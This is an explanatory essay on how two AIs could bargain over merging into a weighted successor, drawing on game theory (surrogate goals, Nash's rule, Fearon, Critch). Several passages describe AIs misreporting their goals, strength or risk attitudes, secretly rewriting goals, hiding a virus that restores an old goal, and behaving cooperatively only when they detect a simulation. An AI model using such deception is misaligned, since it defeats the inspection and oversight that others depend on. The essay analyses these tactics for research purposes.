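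The surrogate has to be rare, so that A doesn't waste resources on it at other times, and unrelated to clips, so that B can't easily threaten both at once. B also has to believe that A cares about it. After the change, A would want to keep its new weakness secret, so Baumann thinks it would be easier to announce the change beforehand. Developers could also build the surrogate goal in from the start. Yudkowsky objected that an AI with a surrogate goal would have a reason to protect the first surrogate with another. Baumann replies that the AI could commit to keeping its new goals, so this method needs a commitment too.

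Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried this with language models. Their surrogate goal was to prevent other people from burning their own money. Each of their 101 scenarios included an ordinary threat, such as spending $100 on negative advertisements, and an equally costly threat to burn $100. They wanted a model to give in to both equally often.

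Explaining the surrogate goal in a prompt worked much less well than fine-tuning the model on examples. A three-step procedure worked about as well as fine-tuning and had the fewest side effects. The model checked for a threat to burn money, rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and then responded to the new version without seeing the original. Hiding the original matters because a model that knows the threat is harmless might be less willing to give in.

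In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so Oesterheld and colleagues had to tell them not to give in to the pointless ones. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, which is now very old. Their experiments tested only the party receiving the threat, so they don't show whether a threatener would believe that the target has the surrogate goal and threaten that goal instead.

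### Improvements that don't depend on who would have won

Surrogate goals are one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*, a concept that Caspar Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever they would have done without it. A and B could therefore adopt one even if each expects the other to back down.

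*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of Chicken. The second driver can go straight, swerve, or concede completely. Conceding completely gives the first driver a payoff of 8 and the second driver 0. The second driver would never choose it because swerving is always better for them.

The drivers agree to write their moves on paper and then use the written moves to decide what really happens:

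| Moves on paper | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first goes straight | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second goes straight | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the drivers have the same incentives as before, and neither does worse in any row. To reach 5 and 3, the second driver concedes and the first pays 3. If both write "straight", a lottery decides whether they crash, with probability 5/12, or both swerve. They have to keep some risk of a crash because going straight would become more attractive without it.

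A and B have less room for this kind of scheme. Three of the four outcomes in their table are on the frontier, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that without side payments, such a scheme can't help two parties who might reach more than one efficient outcome. The scheme can help if side payments are allowed. The largest total in the table is 135 and the regions can supply 140, so A and B could raise every payoff by 2.5.

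### When the other side would go along

B has a reason to accept A's surrogate goal if threatening it works at least as well as threatening the clips. Baumann warns against a surrogate goal that makes threats less profitable, because B might punish A for adopting it by harming A's original goal. If B has to give up slightly less than 5 tacks to make the sphere, it will prefer the sphere to the weapon. But if B gives up too few tacks, A will attract more threats.

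A would also have to be sure that making conflict safer didn't encourage B to demand more. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes "renegotiation", in which the parties keep their original demands but replace a clash with an outcome that is better for both. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, this method can ensure that neither party does worse than if it had fully accepted the other's demand. In the commitment race, A would get at least 48 clips and B at least 32 tacks instead of a war. But if they got exactly (48, 32), neither could lose by committing, so both might always demand 84 and never reach (65, 70). The Center therefore expects an AI to take part only if doing so doesn't lead the other to raise its demands, but how an AI could tell is an open question.

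There may also be many safe improvements to choose from, and each party will prefer those that favour it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games at each of several sizes and found that allowing side payments made improvements more common, but also tended to make choosing between them a harder bargaining problem. Any of the improvements would still be better for both parties than the original game, so they have less to lose if they settle for one they don't like best.

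Timing could prevent an agreement too. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks surrogate goals may work only if AIs adopt them before making other bargaining commitments. It gives the example of developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal.

### The effect on the weights

The table shows how commitments change the merger when A and B can't make side payments. Each outcome's weights make it optimal for the successor. Many weight ratios would do this at (60, 80), so the table uses the one that meets Harsanyi's condition that the weighted gains be equal.

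| Commitment | Outcome | A's weight divided by B's |
|---|---|---|
| Neither AI commits | (65, 70) | 2 |
| B binds itself to fire the weapon | (60, 80) | about 1.57 |
| A commits first to 84 clips | (84, 32) | 2 |
| B commits first to 84 tacks | (48, 84) | 1/3 |

In a commitment race, the ratio can therefore change sixfold depending on which AI commits first. Except at (60, 80), the agreement must also state the exact division. If B's threat is binding and A adopts a surrogate goal that B finds equally useful, the weights stay at 1.57 to 1. A still gives up 5 clips because of the threat but no longer risks losing another 20 if the talks fail.

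## Whether each AI can check the other's strength and goals

The last table assumed that A and B know each other's fallbacks and goals. In a real merger, each AI would have to supply some of this information itself, and every rule gives it a reason to misstate something. Nash's rule rewards an AI for overstating its fallback, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule for exaggerating its best case. Under range normalisation, an AI gains weight by hiding its best or worst outcomes, which makes its range look smaller. The CoCo value rewards it for overstating the damage it could do. Even if A and B agreed to pool everything and split it equally, each could keep whatever it hid.

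### Disagreeing about who would win

Suppose A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning a war, while B thinks it has a 60% chance. These estimates add up to 130%, so at least one is wrong. If war destroyed nothing, A would expect 70 clips from fighting and B would expect 60 tacks. But (70, 60) is on the frontier, so no merger would look better to both AIs than war.

War usually destroys things, which makes a deal possible again. If war would destroy a quarter of the output, A expects 52.5 clips from fighting and B expects 45 tacks. Both now prefer any point on the frontier between (52.5, 82.5) and (77.5, 45). Nash's rule gives (65, 70), the same deal as when both put A's chance of winning at 60%. Compared with that case, A expects 7.5 more clips and B expects 15 more tacks, and these differences cancel out on that part of the frontier. If each AI were certain of victory, they could agree only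 if war would destroy more than a third of the output.

Fearon makes the same point with two parties who have to divide $100. Each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum. If their chances are even, each expects $30 from fighting, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. If both feel sure of winning, each expects $80 and no split will satisfy them. In general, if A's chance of winning is p and war would cost the two sides cA and cB, measured as fractions of the prize, both prefer peace when A's share is between

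p − cA and p + cB

This range always exists if the parties agree on p, don't enjoy gambling and can divide the prize finely enough. Fearon therefore thinks that anyone explaining a war has to explain why the two sides didn't find a deal in the range, not just say that both expected to gain from fighting.

Disagreement about the odds only partly explains why two parties fail to reach a deal. Two rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so if they disagree, each must know something the other doesn't. Each should realise that its own estimate is therefore unreliable. They could pool what they know, agree on the odds and find a deal, unless something stops them from sharing it honestly.

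### Why asking doesn't help

Misjudging the other side's costs can also cause a war, even when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose both AIs put A's chance of winning at 60%, and A can make one final offer. A expects 45 clips from war. B expects 30 tacks, or 40 if it has secretly protected its factories. A can offer 40 tacks, which B will certainly accept, and keep 80 clips. Or it can offer just over 30 tacks and keep almost 85 clips, but then a protected B will fight. A expects more clips from the lower offer if it is more than 87.5% sure that B is unprotected.

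A could ask B whether it has protected its factories, but B would say yes either way, so A would learn nothing. Fearon argues that a statement is informative only if making it involves a loss or risk that a weaker party would be unwilling to accept. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but German leaders dismissed the warnings because they expected Russia to make such threats whether or not it meant them. States can send more informative signals by building weapons or mobilising troops, but doing so can increase the risk of war.

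Sometimes a party would like to reveal its strength, but proving it would weaken the party. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russia's leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while Japan's chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. If the Russians had known this too, they might have made concessions. But they had no reason to believe Japan if it simply announced its strength, and explaining how it planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

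Fearon's other main explanation for war is that the parties may be unable to commit to a deal. A declining state may attack because it fears the terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. An immediate merger would avoid this problem, since neither AI would keep resources it could use to outgrow the other. But either AI could still attack before the handover. If war would destroy a quarter of the output and whichever AI attacked first would win 90% of the time, A would need 67.5 clips and B 67.5 tacks from the merger to have no reason to attack first, and the regions can't supply both.

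### Agreeing to an inspection

AIs might be able to prove things to each other that states can't. Suppose war would destroy a quarter of the output, and B has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning from 40% to 60%. The AIs could agree on a way to check B's claim and sign a contract before the inspection. They would merge at (60, 80) if the inspection confirms the claim and at (65, 70) otherwise, which are the outcomes Nash's rule recommends in the two cases.

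This works only if B can reveal the weapon without losing its advantage. If A backs out after the inspection and builds a defence, B's chance drops back to 40%. A can infer from the request for an inspection alone that there is something to look for. B could also show A fake weapons, so A has to be able to test what it sees.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) analyses a similar case. A country knows whether its army is strong, and its defences have a weak point in one of two places. An enemy wouldn't risk attacking one of them at random, but inspectors sent to assess the army would also find the weak point. If the enemy thinks a strong army is unlikely, it makes a low offer. A country with a strong army then rejects the offer and fights, because letting the inspectors in would leave it worse off.

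In simpler cases, the possibility of inspection is enough to reveal every party's strength. The strongest parties invite inspectors, so others assume that anyone who refuses is weak. The next strongest then invite inspectors too, and so on. Some AIs would rather avoid this. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives the example of an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who can't tell which it is only raids the fields. If the AI is known to be unable to lie, its silence reveals that the castle is weak, and the attacker destroys it. The AI may therefore do better on average if nobody can trust what it says.

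In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each AI hands its decisions to a program that reveals the AI's secrets only if the other program does the same and keeps to the agreed plan. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that with such programs, any efficient outcome can be stable if it gives each party at least what it could secure without cooperating. A and B could then agree on the odds and use them to calculate the fallbacks. They would still have to agree on a rule for choosing among the possible outcomes, because the theorem doesn't provide one.

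### Pretending not to mind risk

An AI can misstate its goals as well as its strength. Nash's rule gives less to a side that dislikes risk, as it did in the tariff negotiation between the European Union and a country that wanted to join. Suppose A and B divide 100 units of energy and only A dislikes risk, with a utility equal to the square root of what it receives. A gets 33.3 units, but it would get 50 if it convinced B that it didn't mind risk.

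Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, summarises the general result that, under both Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, a party does better when its opponent is more risk-averse but otherwise has the same preferences. Each party therefore wants to appear less risk-averse than it is. Under Nash's rule, if everyone knows that neither party likes risk, each does best to claim that it is indifferent to risk, whatever the other claims. If they are dividing a single good, each then gets half.

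A shouldn't go further and pretend to enjoy risk. If the AIs can use lotteries, Nash's rule would then give A an even chance of getting all 100 units. Given its actual preferences, A values that chance only as much as 25 units for certain, which is less than it would get by being honest.

The effect of risk aversion also depends on which risks a party dislikes. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, show that a bargainer is weakened by fear of a breakdown or a very bad deal. A party can be more cautious than another about every gamble between acceptable deals and still be tougher to bargain with. Risk aversion usually weakens a bargainer, but Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, found that a more risk-averse party can get better terms when a deal might leave it worse off than no deal would. If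 the successor might malfunction and produce fewer clips than A could have made alone, A may benefit from seeming more risk-averse than it is.

With two regions, A can also lie about which one it wants more. If both AIs are honest, Nash's rule gives (60, 80). Suppose A instead claims to value region 2 almost four times as much as region 1, as B does. A then seems to give up a great deal by letting B have most of region 2, so Nash's rule gives A all of region 1 and about three eighths of region 2. Measured by the AIs' true values, the outcome is about (75, 50).

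B can misreport too, and Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, studied what happens when both parties do. Many of the stable results are the ones the parties would reach by starting with equal resources and trading at market prices. In the example, these results cover the whole frontier from (75, 50) through (60, 80) to (50, 83.3). Lying therefore needn't waste anything, but A and B then have a new dispute over which pair of lies to settle on.

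A merger discourages some of these lies because the successor inherits the goals that the AIs declare. If A is averse to risk but pretends to be indifferent to it, the successor will take gambles with A's share of the resources that A would strongly oppose. A would not face this penalty in a trade, because it would keep control of whatever it received.

### When good deals have to fail

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that in some situations no bargaining procedure can solve the problem of private information. In their model, a seller owns one indivisible object and a buyer may want it. Each knows only its own value for the object, and the ranges of possible values overlap. The theorem says that no procedure can have all four of these properties:

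- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more.
- Each party does best by being honest if the other is honest.
- Neither party expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside the deal has to subsidise it.

Suppose A owns a factory, B wants to buy it with energy, and the factory's value to each AI is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units. They both name a price, and if B's is higher, they trade at the average. In one equilibrium, A asks for two thirds of its value plus 25, and B offers two thirds of its value plus 8.3. If the factory is worth 40 to A and 60 to B, A asks for 51.7 and B offers 48.3, so they miss a deal that would have helped both. They trade only when B's value is at least 25 units higher than A's. This procedure misses 44% of the worthwhile trades and 16% of the possible gains, but no other voluntary procedure does better on average without a subsidy.

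For mergers, the theorem suggests that even perfectly rational AIs may sometimes reject a good deal. But it applies only when they aren't sure that a deal is worthwhile. If A and B both know that (60, 80) is better for each of them than any fallback it might have, they can agree to it without revealing anything.

The theorem also depends on the assumptions that the two values are independent and that each could fall anywhere in its range. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that if the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, with equal chances, a fixed price of 2 leads to a trade exactly when the buyer values the good more than the seller does. *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, a section of an economics textbook, cites work showing that the result can change when the parties' information is correlated or the goods come in continuous quantities. A and B can divide their regions,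 so the theorem doesn't apply directly to their main bargain. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) studies the case of two assets, in which it matters who owns what at the start.

Fixing the exchange rate in advance may not remove the reason to lie. According to *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* (Segal-Halevi and Hassidim, 2017), a fixed price avoids the impossibility for a single object if one counts only the trades that both parties want at that price. But the impossibility returns when there are several units or several kinds of goods.

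The theorem also assumes that neither party can verify the other's value. DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs avoid the impossibility because they can prove what private information they have. The parties can also avoid it by committing to a procedure before they learn their own values, when each still expects to gain on average.

### Changing a goal instead of lying about it

A perfect inspection would stop A from lying about its goal, but A could change the goal before the inspection. If A replaced its square-root utility function with a linear one, it could honestly claim 50 units of energy instead of 33.3. That result would be 22% better by its old utility function, but the new A might later accept a gamble that the old A would have refused.

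Miller and colleagues describe a more aggressive change, which works like committing to a demand. An AI that has to split $100 with another AI rewrites its goal so that it counts getting less than $80 as a disaster. Like a commitment, this helps only if the other AI can observe it and hasn't done the same. Better tools for reading goals could therefore encourage AIs to rewrite them.

An AI would do even better if it could fake the change. Miller and colleagues suggest that it might adopt the new goal sincerely but hide a virus that later restores the old one. The AI might not even remember hiding it, so its honest answers would prove nothing. This trick is less useful in a merger, because the original AIs hand over their resources. B mainly has to make sure that the successor contains no such virus, and it can watch the successor being built. But to set the weights fairly, B would also want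 to see A's history to check whether A had the same goal before it expected to bargain.

### What reading the other AI could show

To check B's strength or goals, A needs evidence that the code it receives is the code B actually runs. B may not want A to see all its code, because A could read B's secrets before revealing its own. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that the AIs could put copies of themselves in a secure box where the copies can inspect each other. The copies would report only the agreed information, and the box would delete its contents if either tried to send out anything else. Running a copy to see how it behaves can mislead, since a program that can tell it is in a simulation might cooperate there and cheat outside.

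Neural networks make this harder because their goals and commitments may be spread across huge numbers of parameters. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained AIs could understand each other's goals and commitments without coordination between their developers. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also warns that sharing source code may be impractical. In games where simpler, language-model agents could read each other's programs, the agents both cooperated and deceived each other, according to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025).

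More capable AIs might overcome these difficulties, perhaps by designing successors that are easier to inspect. But Clifton points out in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that this takes time, and an AI that stops to make itself transparent might fall behind its rivals. Early systems might also be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect each other. Some facts may remain hard to check however capable the AIs become. If A can only learn how willing B is to fight by simulating it in many possible wars, a full check may take too much computation, and A may have to bargain using an estimate.

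## Whether the weights should stay fixed after the merger

A and B can't check everything before they merge, so they may still disagree about the facts when they build their successor. Both may then expect to do better if the successor's weights change with what it observes than if they stay fixed.

### Betting on the weights

Suppose a solar storm may arrive before the successor uses either region. The storm wouldn't affect the yields. A thinks the chance of a storm is 90%, and B thinks it is 10%. They could agree that the successor will make only clips if the storm comes and only tacks if it doesn't. A then expects 0.9 × 100 = 90 clips, and B expects 0.9 × 100 = 90 tacks. Both prefer this to (60, 80).

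Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proved that an efficient successor has to behave in this way. "Efficient" here means that no other plan looks better to one party without looking worse to the other, when each judges by its own beliefs. The successor uses A's beliefs to estimate how many clips an action will bring and B's beliefs to estimate how many tacks. It also updates the weights:

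A's current weight = A's starting weight × the probability A gave to what the successor has since observed

B's weight changes by the same rule, and both probabilities take the successor's own actions as given. If the weights start equal, a storm raises the ratio of A's weight to B's to 0.9/0.1 = 9. That is above 2, so the successor makes only clips. Without a storm, the ratio falls to 1/9, which is below 1/3, so it makes only tacks.

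The rule follows from how the AIs calculate their expectations. Before the merger, they want to maximize A's weight times the clips A expects plus B's weight times the tacks B expects. In calculating these expectations, A multiplies clips made after a storm by 0.9, while B multiplies tacks made after a storm by only 0.1. The successor has to keep those factors once it sees the storm, or it will abandon the plan that looked best at the start.

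No fixed ratio of weights lets both AIs expect more than they get at (60, 80). The successor never makes more than 80 tacks if the ratio is 2 or higher, and never makes more than 60 clips if the ratio is 1/3 or lower.

Critch treats the successor as if it didn't know which of two worlds it was in. In one, A's beliefs are correct and clips are what matters, and in the other, B's beliefs are correct and tacks are what matters. The weights are the probabilities of the two worlds, and the successor updates them by Bayes's rule. Critch admits that tying facts to values like this is odd, but suggests that a mind that worked this way might feel it was discovering the answer to a moral question.

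A and B must disagree strongly before any bet benefits both, because (60, 80) is a corner of the frontier. Each extra clip for A after a storm means 2 fewer tacks for B, and each extra tack for B without a storm means 3 fewer clips for A. If A puts the chance of a storm at 70% and B puts it at 30%, no bet improves on (60, 80) for both. Their estimates would have to be further apart than about 71% and 29%.

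But small disagreements can add up. Suppose the successor takes a series of readings, and A expects 60% of them to be high while B expects 40%. Each high reading multiplies the ratio of A's weight to B's by 1.5, and each low one divides it by 1.5. If the weights start equal, the successor will make only clips once it has seen two more high readings than low ones, and only tacks once it has seen three more low than high.

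The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights. A successor that gives B no weight is also efficient, as Critch points out, so A and B still need to bargain over the starting weights.

### What happens to the loser

If the storm comes, B gets no tacks. It might still think it made a sensible bet, but it would prefer a different successor.

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) reports a simulation in which the weights shift as an agent crosses a frozen lake. One party wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would work. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that a fifth of moves would slip in the wrong direction. On a lake where every move worked, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each successful move raised the first party's relative weight by a quarter, and after eight in a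 row the agent turned towards goal 1. The second party's expected reward stayed high until that turn, then dropped sharply. On a slippery lake, the first move slipped. The first party had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero. An AI that merges on these terms should therefore be very careful about assigning zero probability to any outcome.

Desai and colleagues worry that a losing party may be tempted to stop cooperating. B can't do so after a full merger, because it has already handed over its resources. But suppose both AIs could still start a war, with an expected result of (45, 30) whether or not there was a storm. B would rather fight than accept (100, 0). To prevent a war, the successor would have to limit the outcomes to (85, 30) after a storm and (45, 85) without one. Both AIs still prefer this smaller bet to the (65, 70) that Nash's rule would give them, because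 A expects 81 clips from it and B expects 79.5 tacks.

A more basic objection is that the gain from betting exists only in the AIs' expectations. The regions can't produce an average of 90 clips and 90 tacks, whatever the chance of a storm. If the chance is really 50%, the average result of the full bet is (50, 50), which A and B could have had without merging. If the chance is between 20% and 60%, the bet leaves both with less on average than (60, 80).

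Critch doesn't recommend following the theorem. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), he said that the behaviour it describes can lead to many bad outcomes. He is interested in efficient plans because a party may walk away if an inefficient plan needlessly gives it less than its fallback. But he warned that a plan designed only to get both sides to agree might exploit their different beliefs and, in effect, make them bet against each other.

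Economists have run into the same problem. Peitler and Schlag cite a result by Mongin that when members of a group differ in both beliefs and goals, the group can't always respect their unanimous preferences and also maximise expected utility using one set of beliefs. Some theorists respond by relaxing the unanimity requirement. That seems reasonable for the storm bet, since A and B favour it for opposite reasons and at least one of them must be badly wrong.

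### Agreeing on the facts first

If A and B share their evidence and both conclude that the storm has a 50% chance of coming, the ratio of their weights stays the same whether or not it comes. The successor makes 60 clips and 80 tacks in either case. In general, if the parties have the same beliefs, the weights stay constant and the merged utility is the weighted sum from Harsanyi's theorem. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), another version of Critch's paper, derives this as a special case.

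Even rational AIs might not come to share the same beliefs. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two people can't knowingly disagree if they started with the same beliefs and would learn from evidence in the same way. But Critch told Filan that these assumptions are far from true of people, who begin with different genes and cultures. He also doubts that people usually know exactly what they disagree about, since longer conversations tend to reveal that they were using words differently or had different information. AIs trained by separate developers on different data might have both problems, though they could perhaps compare their evidence more thoroughly than people can.

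Critch's model assumes that the parties have already made this comparison and still disagree. If they haven't, A should wonder what B knows when B offers to bet so heavily against the storm. A might give up some of its weight in return for B's information, but the theorem doesn't cover that kind of trade. The theorem also doesn't cover an AI that changes its mind by thinking longer, without seeing anything new. Critch considers this omission a major shortcoming because every real reasoner changes its mind this way.

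A and B should therefore exchange evidence before they set the weights, and bet only on whatever disagreement remains. However, they may not want to be frank, because an AI might get better terms by claiming beliefs it doesn't hold, just as it might by overstating its fallback.

### Drawing the weights by lottery

Even if A and B agree on every fact, one pair of weights may not be enough to carry out their deal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, (66.7, 66.7), lies on a straight edge of the frontier, so the successor can choose it only if the ratio of the weights is exactly 2. But that ratio also leaves the successor free to give B anything from 80 tacks to none.

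Small errors would then matter a great deal. If region 2 turned out to yield 41 clips instead of 40, a successor with a ratio of 2 would value them at 82 tacks and prefer them to the 80 tacks it could make there, so B would get nothing. If the region yielded 39 clips, B would get all 80 tacks.

A and B can avoid this by bargaining over a lottery for the weights. With a probability of 1/6, they set the ratio at 3, which leads to (100, 0). With a probability of 5/6, they set it at 1, which leads to (60, 80). On average, A gets

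1/6 × 100 + 5/6 × 60 = 66.7 clips

and B gets 5/6 × 80 = 66.7 tacks. They can't just use the average of the two ratios, 1.33, because that would lead to (60, 80) every time. The lottery also isn't sensitive to small errors, since neither ratio is close to a point where the successor would switch. If region 2 yields 41 clips, A's average rises only to 66.8 and B's doesn't change.

The draw has to happen before the successor takes over, because a successor that maximises a weighted sum would have no reason to hold the draw. In Critch's model, the machine draws random numbers at the start, uses them to choose one complete plan, and never draws again. Both AIs have to trust the draw, and B has to accept a one-in-six chance of getting no tacks.

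If that risk is a problem, A and B could instead write the division of region 2 into their agreement, which gives them (66.7, 66.7) for certain. The lottery is more useful for goods they can't divide and for all-or-nothing goals. An instruction about region 2 doesn't cover what the successor should do if that region becomes unusable or a third becomes available, whereas weights apply to any new choice.

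As another remedy, Critch suggests changing the utility functions slightly so that the frontier curves and each point on it has its own ratio. This removes the tie but leaves the outcome almost as sensitive as before to small changes in the ratio or in a region's yield. For example, suppose the successor valued c clips at c − 0.0001c², which never lowers their value by more than 1%. A ratio of about 2.03 would then select (66.7, 66.7), but a ratio of 2.04 would give A 98 clips, and if region 2 yielded 41 clips, the successor would again make no tacks.

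### Bargaining afresh over every choice

A successor could do without weights and apply Nash's rule or the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule to each decision. Peitler and Schlag give a short proof that its choices would then not fit any rational ranking of the options, a point they call well known.

Suppose the successor can satisfy A completely or B completely, and can compromise only by tossing a coin. Both rules select a fair toss. If the successor is acting on a ranking, it must rank the toss above satisfying A for certain. But the toss already gives a 50% chance of satisfying A, so it can be better only if satisfying B is better than satisfying A. The same argument, starting from B, implies that satisfying A is better than satisfying B, which contradicts the first conclusion.

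The argument relies on the *independence axiom*, the principle that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, shouldn't change which of the two an agent prefers. *On The Independence Axiom* argues that agents can drop this axiom without becoming irrational or open to exploitation. The essay points to work on updateless decision theory, in which an agent sticks to the plan it would have chosen at the outset.

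The successor can be exploited if it applies Nash's rule again after the toss. Suppose the coin favours clips. The successor still faces the same two options as before, so under the rule it tosses again. It would give up some resources for another toss, and it could go on doing so without ever making anything. It can avoid this by treating the first toss as final, but then it is carrying out an earlier plan rather than applying the rule to each choice as it comes.

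Bargaining again after the merger also wastes gains, just as bargaining over each region separately would. Suppose only one of the two regions will be usable, and each is equally likely. If the successor waits to learn which one it is and then applies Nash's rule, it will split that region in half. A and B will get (30, 10) from region 1 or (20, 40) from region 2, which averages (25, 25). A successor with equal fixed weights would make only clips in region 1 or only tacks in region 2, for an average of (30, 40). Before they know which region will be usable, both AIs should prefer the fixed weights.

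With fixed weights, B gets nothing if region 1 is the usable one. B may find this unfair when it happens, but the same policy would have given it 80 tacks if region 2 had been usable instead.

Peitler and Schlag themselves propose adding utilities on a common scale. For a bargain, they recommend a scale based on the available deals. For a policymaker who faces one decision after another, they recommend a scale based on every possible outcome, which keeps the decisions consistent because it doesn't change with the options. A merger involves both situations. A and B could use a bargaining rule once to choose among complete plans for every future they can foresee, and then give the successor the weights that the chosen plan implies.

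Fixing the weights requires A and B to foresee a great deal. If region 2 unexpectedly yields 100 clips instead of 40, a successor with equal weights leaves B with nothing, while one that counts a clip as half a tack makes no use of the extra clips. A new bargain under Nash's rule would avoid both extremes by giving (80, 64). Fixed weights keep the successor's choices consistent, but it may not respond to a surprise as A and B would have wanted.

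### Renegotiation after a shift in power

If A and B still exist after the merger, they could try to change the weights later, but they would rarely both want to. After the storm, for example, any change from (100, 0) that helps B leaves A with fewer clips, so A will refuse. An unforeseen opportunity doesn't give them both a reason to renegotiate either, as long as the successor uses it efficiently.

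A shift in power is different because it lets one AI insist on new terms. Suppose A and B keep separate forces while they pursue a common goal. They agreed on (65, 70) when A had a 60% chance of winning a war that would destroy a quarter of the output. If A's chance rises to 90% before they use the regions, Nash's rule would give about (81.9, 36.3). A then has a reason to reopen the deal, and B would rather concede than fight.

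B may foresee this when it first considers the merger. If B expects A to become certain of victory, it also expects the terms to move to (87.5, 25). B can expect 30 tacks from fighting immediately, so it may attack even though both AIs would prefer (65, 70) to war. Fearon describes the same commitment problem in declining states. If the terms could be renegotiated, each AI would also have a reason to keep building up its forces after the merger.

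Economists study this problem with repeated games in which the players can jointly change their plan at any point. Miller and Watson found that how well the players can do depends critically on their relative bargaining power, even though they negotiate openly. That result concerns parties that can still act on their own.

A full merger avoids the problem, but a jointly trained successor may be less final, because developers who can train it once can usually train it again. They might then negotiate a second time, and their relative strength at that point could affect the new terms.

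Expected changes in power can still affect fixed weights. If A expects to grow stronger, it will ask for a higher weight at the start or delay the merger until it has grown. B might accept the higher weight if a later bargain would probably be worse for B. The fixed weights would then partly reflect the balance of power the AIs expected in the future, rather than the one that existed when they agreed.

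## How the terms change with three or more AIs

A merged AI may later have to bargain with a third AI, and what each AI gets can depend on which of them merged first. Suppose a third AI, C, wants staples. A, B and C have 120 units of energy to divide, and each can turn one unit into one item. If any of them refuses a deal, nobody gets anything. Nash's rule extends to three parties by maximizing the product of all three gains, so each AI gets 40 units. But if B and C merge first and their successor then bargains with A, the product includes only two gains, so A gets 60 units and B and C get 30 each.

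Harsanyi described this *joint-bargaining paradox* in 1977, in which bargaining as a group can leave the members worse off than bargaining separately. In the example, all three AIs value energy at the same constant rate, so the successor's weights are equal whether or not B and C merge first, and the agreement has to state the split. If each AI's utility were instead the square root of the number of items it got, the weights would determine the split. The weights would be equal after a three-way merger, but if B and C merged first, A's weight would be about 1.41 times B's or C's.

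*The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) discusses one explanation for why joining forces can weaken parties' bargaining position, which is that they give up some of their "rights to talk". Suppose A, B and C are bargaining, and the next proposer is chosen at random. B and C together have two chances in three of making the next proposal while they are separate, but only one in two after they merge.

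A full merger causes the paradox because it replaces two negotiators with one. Imai, in *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem*, reports that when utilities are linear, the paradox disappears if the members of a group sign a contract to share their gains but keep bargaining individually. B and C could therefore sign such a contract now and build a joint successor only after settling with A.

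Parties that dislike risk can even gain from such a contract. In Imai's example, one party is indifferent to risk and the other two are risk-averse, with square-root utilities. With the total scaled to 120 units, Nash's rule gives 60 to the first party and 30 to each of the others. If the two risk-averse parties appoint a single representative and share equally, they get only 40 between them. If they instead promise one member a cut that rises with the square of the group's total, the pair gets 80, because the promise cancels that member's dislike of risk and makes it a tougher negotiator.

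### Copies and the count of parties

An AI can gain influence by splitting if it would lose influence by merging. When A and B divide 120 units under Nash's rule, each gets 60. If A makes a copy of itself and the copy can also veto the deal, A and its copy get 80 in total. With ten copies, A and its copies get 110. Treutlein argued that a goal held by two parties should get more than a goal held by one, but this is much less appealing when one of the two parties created the other.

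One way to remove the incentive is to adjust each group's bargaining power for its size. Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, derive a family of rules in which a group with c members has bargaining power proportional to

c^α

where α is a constant of at least zero. If α is 0, the rule counts groups, so B and C together get 60 of the 120 units. If α is 1, it counts members, and they get 80, the same as if they had stayed separate. With α at 2, they would get 96 and would have a strong reason to merge.

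Vidal-Puga likewise gives larger groups more chances to make proposals. Vidal-Puga (2012), the published version of the same paper, reports that the paradox then disappears for convex games, in which a party adds more value when it joins a larger group.

Counting members protects AIs that merge, but it also rewards a group for adding members that contribute nothing. Suppose A and B can produce 120 units together, while C contributes nothing and can't block anything. A and B would normally get 60 each. If C joins B, Vidal-Puga's formula gives 40 to A, 70 to B and 10 to C. Vidal-Puga argues that a party that contributes nothing may still have bargaining power. That is a poor principle for AIs that can easily copy themselves, because they could gain a larger share by adding copies that contribute nothing.

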